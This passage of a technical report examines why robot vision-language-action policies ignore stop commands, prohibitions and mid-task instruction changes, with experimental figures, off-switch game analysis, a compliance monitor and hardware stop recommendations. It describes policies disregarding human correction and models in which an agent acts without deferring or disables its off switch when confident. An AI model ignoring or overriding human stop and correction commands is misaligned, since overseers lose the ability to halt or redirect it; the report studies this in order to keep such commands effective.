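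Only the fixes for lock-in to one object and for unfamiliar wording raised success above 85%. With guidance, π0.5 still failed on nearly four out of five swapped instructions, which is too unreliable for a robot that people need to redirect.

To decide whether to try guidance, a team can measure the difference between the policy's predictions for two instructions in the same scene. If the difference points toward the requested object, guidance may help. If it points to the object's old place, separating the two routes is better. If there is almost no difference, the team needs new training data with several tasks in each scene. It should retrain from the base model if possible, because no one has shown how fully a policy recovers from an established shortcut.

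## Keeping human instructions effective after deployment

The instructions people most need a working robot to follow are "stop", "don't do that" and "do the other thing instead". These are also the instructions a policy is least likely to have learned. Demonstrations rarely contain them, because operators record tasks they want done from start to finish. These instructions also conflict with what the scene suggests, because people give them when the robot is doing, or about to do, something they don't want.

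A policy's average success rate hardly reflects this problem. If one episode in 1,000 contains a stop command, ignoring every stop command lowers the policy's success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A team would need about 365,000 episodes of each policy to measure a difference that small between two policies that succeed about 95% of the time. If the team tests stop commands directly, 59 successes in a row are enough to show that the policy obeys them more than 95% of the time.

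An average also counts all failures equally. If ignoring one stop command does as much harm as failing 1,000 tasks, the policy that ignores stop commands does as much harm overall as one that fails every task.

The imitation loss averages over frames, so it gives stop commands even less weight than their share of episodes suggests. If one episode in a thousand contains a stop command, and the command changes the correct movement in a tenth of that episode's frames, it affects about 0.01% of the training frames. A team can compensate by showing the existing examples more often during training, but many datasets have no such examples.

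### Telling a robot what not to do

When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 when they gave the ordinary request. The three-trial difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that "do not" made the robot less likely to do the task.

A scene shortcut can't fully explain such failures. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested OpenVLA on LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task. They forbade one task at a time, using five wordings such as "do not" and "never". OpenVLA did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 episodes (79%), about the same as its 78% success rate when they asked for a task normally. In the other 25 episodes it completed no task, but it also stalled in 22% of episodes with ordinary instructions,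 so those 25 aren't evidence that it obeyed the prohibition.

The word "not" did reach the network, since a linear probe could tell it from a neutral word with 100% accuracy in layer 4 and 76% in layer 28. But a second probe, which predicted the robot's goal, gave similar results for a task and its negation. None of the ten instructions in the fine-tuning data included a negation, and the policy had learned to do the task that the words named. A prohibition contains nearly all the words of the request it reverses.

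Both studies forbade whole tasks. Neither tested limits on how the robot does a task, such as "don't tilt the cup".

Withdrawing the instruction often doesn't stop a robot, because the policy falls back on a default task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) proposes a gate that compares the predicted movements with and without the instruction and uses the difference to decide whether the robot should start. The gate could catch a blank instruction, but it is less suited to prohibitions, because "do not open the drawer" may change the prediction as much as "open the drawer" does. It would also block valid requests if the policy's movements hardly depend on the text.

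If operators add a list of standing rules to every instruction, the extra text can itself disrupt the policy. In *Heed*, Yardımcı (2026) added a 500-token note to the instructions for GR00T. The note only repeated that it contained no instruction, yet success fell from 82 to 33 episodes out of 100. After fine-tuning with notes of varying length, the policy succeeded in 88 of 100 episodes with the long note. This shows that the policy had learned to tolerate the extra text, but it doesn't show whether the policy would obey rules written there.

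### Changing the task midway

Yardımcı also tested what happens when a person changes the instruction while the robot is moving. The tests again used the Goal suite, with 12 pairs of tasks. The new instruction arrived at 40% or 70% of the original task's usual duration, when that task was still unfinished. Each row of the table gives the outcomes of 1,080 episodes.

| Policy | Time of the change | Completed the new task | Completed only the old task | Completed neither |
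|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 40% | 5.6% | 50.1% | 44.4% |
| GR00T | 70% | 3.3% | 72.8% | 23.9% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 0.8% | 26.7% | 72.5% |
| π0.5 | 70% | 0.8% | 31.8% | 67.4% |

When the instruction did not change during an episode, GR00T succeeded in about 82% of episodes on this suite and π0.5 in 89%. Both policies could therefore pass a swapped-instruction test, in which the robot gets the instruction before it moves, and still ignore almost every change to the instruction once it is moving.

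GR00T did only the new task in 34% of episodes when the change came after 10% of the usual time, but in only 4% when it came after 25%.

The likely reason is that an instruction becomes redundant during an episode, even if it was essential at the start. Once the arm is on its way to the stove, its position and the image are enough to predict the next movement. In an ordinary demonstration the instruction never changes, so the policy can ignore it from then on without increasing its training error. Results from Grant and colleagues are consistent with this. When they disabled individual features inside GR00T early in an episode, success fell to 70%, almost as low as when they disabled them throughout. Disabling them later left success at 86%.

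*Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) measures the problem with a transmission ratio. The ratio divides how far a new instruction shifts the predicted movement in the right direction by how far the movement would have to shift to begin the new task. A ratio of 1 means the policy makes the full correction, and 0 means it makes none. Unlike the success rate, the ratio can show whether a policy started to respond but failed to finish the task.

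Training policies on examples where the instruction changes seems to work well. According to Yardımcı, the same paper used a scripted program to move the arm from the old task toward the new one, then returned control to the policy. Training π0.5 to imitate recordings of this raised its success after a late change of instruction from about 1% to between 85% and 92%. *SwitchVLA* (2025) also found that a policy trained to switch tasks did much better than ordinary policies, which mostly failed when the instruction changed mid-task.

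Results vary between studies for policies that were not trained to handle instruction changes. Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction partway through 285 episodes, and OpenVLA followed the change in 35% of them. It succeeded in 24 out of 24 attempts for some pairs of tasks and never for others. Both tasks in each pair involved the same object, so the robot could sometimes continue the movement it had begun and change only the destination. Yardımcı cites another benchmark, DeRail, on which π0.5's success fell from 90% to 34% as the change came later in the episode. A team should therefore test the changes its users will ask for.

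### When an agent expects to gain nothing by listening

All these policies failed to connect a command with the right movement. An agent could also ignore instructions because, according to its own model, it already predicts people's wishes so well that their instructions add no information. More practice with rare commands would fix the first problem, but not an agent's misplaced confidence in its predictions.

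*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this second case with a simple model. A robot is considering an action with an uncertain value, U, to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero.

Suppose the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive. The robot then gains the following by waiting instead of choosing for itself:

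E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero when the robot is certain about U.

For example, a robot is about to clear a table. It estimates a 90% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 10% chance that it will ruin something, which is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Waiting and listening to the owner is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 2 more, because the owner would prevent the damage.

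Suppose the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer, at the same rate whether the action is good or bad. The last column shows how often the owner can be wrong before the robot does better by acting at once.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for an owner who is never wrong | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
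| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | None |

If the owner is wrong 5% of the time, the robot waits when it is 90% confident that its action is good, but not when it is 99% confident. If it estimates 99% when the true chance is 90%, it acts and gets 7 on average, when waiting would have averaged 8.45.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. The robot never disables its off switch when the person is fully rational, but when the person makes mistakes, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty isn't always enough, since the robot in the table that is 99% confident is still uncertain.

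The original game also assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot still doesn't always defer.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue against complete obedience. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, so a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. But the robot needs a good model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, such as keeping the papers on the table in order, more data can make the robot confident in the wrong conclusion. They suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

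A more basic objection is that a VLA trained by imitation is unlike the agent in these models. It doesn't estimate anyone's preferences or calculate the value of waiting, so we can't fix the problem by making it uncertain about U.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams, in which arrows join the agent's observations, its decision and its objective. The paper defines a response incentive for a variable as present when every optimal policy must change its decision when that variable changes. An agent certain of a person's wishes has no response incentive for the person's instruction. A policy trained on a dataset where the scene always reveals the task has none either, because a policy that sees only the image can reach the same training loss.

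A policy can still respond to an instruction without a response incentive. As the experiment with the colored squares showed, pretraining can keep an instruction influential even when the policy no longer needs it to fit the data. But further training could remove that influence, because nothing in the objective preserves it.

A developer can create a response incentive by making the reward depend on the command itself and giving commands that the agent can't predict. Ignoring a command then lowers the reward, however well the agent predicts what people usually want. But this also rewards the agent for carrying out mistaken commands, which is usually acceptable for "stop", since the agent can resume later, but riskier for "throw that away".

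### Does reinforcement learning make policies listen?

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries tasks itself and training favors the actions that earned a reward. Doing this after imitation could strengthen or weaken the effect of instructions, probably depending on how developers set up the reward. If each scene has only one rewarded task, the policy can earn the full reward by repeating its habit. If several tasks are possible and only the requested one is rewarded, the policy has to use the instruction at the start, but not necessarily later.

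Yardımcı proposes an obedience reward to cover later changes as well:

reward = task reward + 0.5 × obedience reward

The robot receives the obedience reward when it fulfills its current instruction, and the task reward if the last instruction is fulfilled when the episode ends. During training, the instruction changes partway through an episode, and finishing the old task after the change earns no reward. The planned commands include new goals, prohibitions, two-step instructions and corrections such as "stop, put it back".

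This rewards the policy for continuing to use the instruction, but Yardımcı presents the benefit as a hypothesis and has measured only how policies behave before such training. Rewards would be rare at first, since GR00T completed the new task in only 4.4% of the episodes in the table. Starting with very early changes, which GR00T followed more often, might help.

Another difficulty is that this kind of training relies on an estimate of future reward. Yardımcı cites MAVIC, work on groups of agents in which that estimate mixed up the rewards for the old and new instructions when the instructions changed. Correcting the estimate prevented this.

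The evidence therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning generally strengthens or weakens the effect of instructions on a policy's actions. To find out, a team could measure that effect before and after a reinforcement learning run, and compare training with fixed instructions to training with changing ones.

### Rules for a deployed policy

A team should repeat its swapped-instruction tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the new data seem unrelated to language. Experiments show that a small set of narrow demonstrations can cause lock-in, and that the fine-tuning recipe can matter as much as the data. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that when OpenVLA-OFT was given another task's instruction in the Object scenes, it still did the old task in 96% of episodes, compared with 2% for the earlier OpenVLA. The earlier model may not have done the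 new task either, but the two models responded to the text very differently.

These figures cover only the six pairs in which the newly requested object was present. The robot could not have followed the instruction in the other four, so a team that generates its tests automatically should screen out such pairs.

Stop commands, prohibitions and mid-episode changes each need their own pass mark. Experiments also support testing them separately, since GR00T did well with instructions given at the start but almost always failed when they changed later. Where to set the pass marks is a matter of judgment. To show that a policy obeys more than 99% of stop commands, a team needs 299 successes without a failure, spread over different scenes and moments in the task. For prohibitions, the team should also count how often the robot stalls on ordinary requests, so that it doesn't mistake a general failure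 to act for obedience.

Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 reacted more to changed verbs and GR00T more to changed nouns, so anyone who switches models needs to test every kind of command again.

Important prohibitions should not depend on the policy's understanding of "not". Srivastava and Aqlan's results support this directly, though only for one model in one simulated scene. Enforcing a prohibition is more a matter of engineering. Ordinary software can keep the arm out of a forbidden area or limit its speed. If an instruction contains "not" or "never", the software can also hold the robot until a person rephrases the instruction as something to do. Prohibitions that depend on meaning, such as "don't throw away anything important", are much harder to enforce this way.

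When a person wants the robot to do a different task, it may be safest to halt it, return the arm to its starting position and begin a new episode with the new instruction. The reason is that policies respond differently to early and late instructions, but this procedure has not been tested. Restarting would not help in a scene where the policy ignores instructions from the start.

The team should also log cases where the instruction and the policy's habit disagree, including what the person asked for, what the robot did and whether someone had to intervene. Srivastava and Aqlan tested a monitor that could help find these cases. It predicts the robot's goal from the policy's internal activations and raises an alarm if the goal doesn't match the current instruction. Within 60 steps of a change, it flagged 88% of the episodes in which OpenVLA failed to comply and 13% of those in which it complied.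 A version that used only the camera image and the text did about as well, so a team may not need access to the network's internals. But for prohibitions, the monitor was no better than searching for the word "not".

The case for keeping a log of conflicts rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence. The recorded conflicts can become test cases and training examples, but a drop in their number doesn't prove improvement, because people may have stopped giving instructions that the robot ignores.

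Every robot that could hurt someone needs a physical stop that doesn't pass through the learned policy. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop function. The stop button should act on the motors through a separate safety circuit. For some robots, cutting the power at once would drop a heavy object or let the arm fall, so the circuit should first bring the arm to a controlled halt. The case for a separate stop rests on engineering practice and on the argument that no number of successful tests can guarantee that a learned policy will obey the next command to stop.
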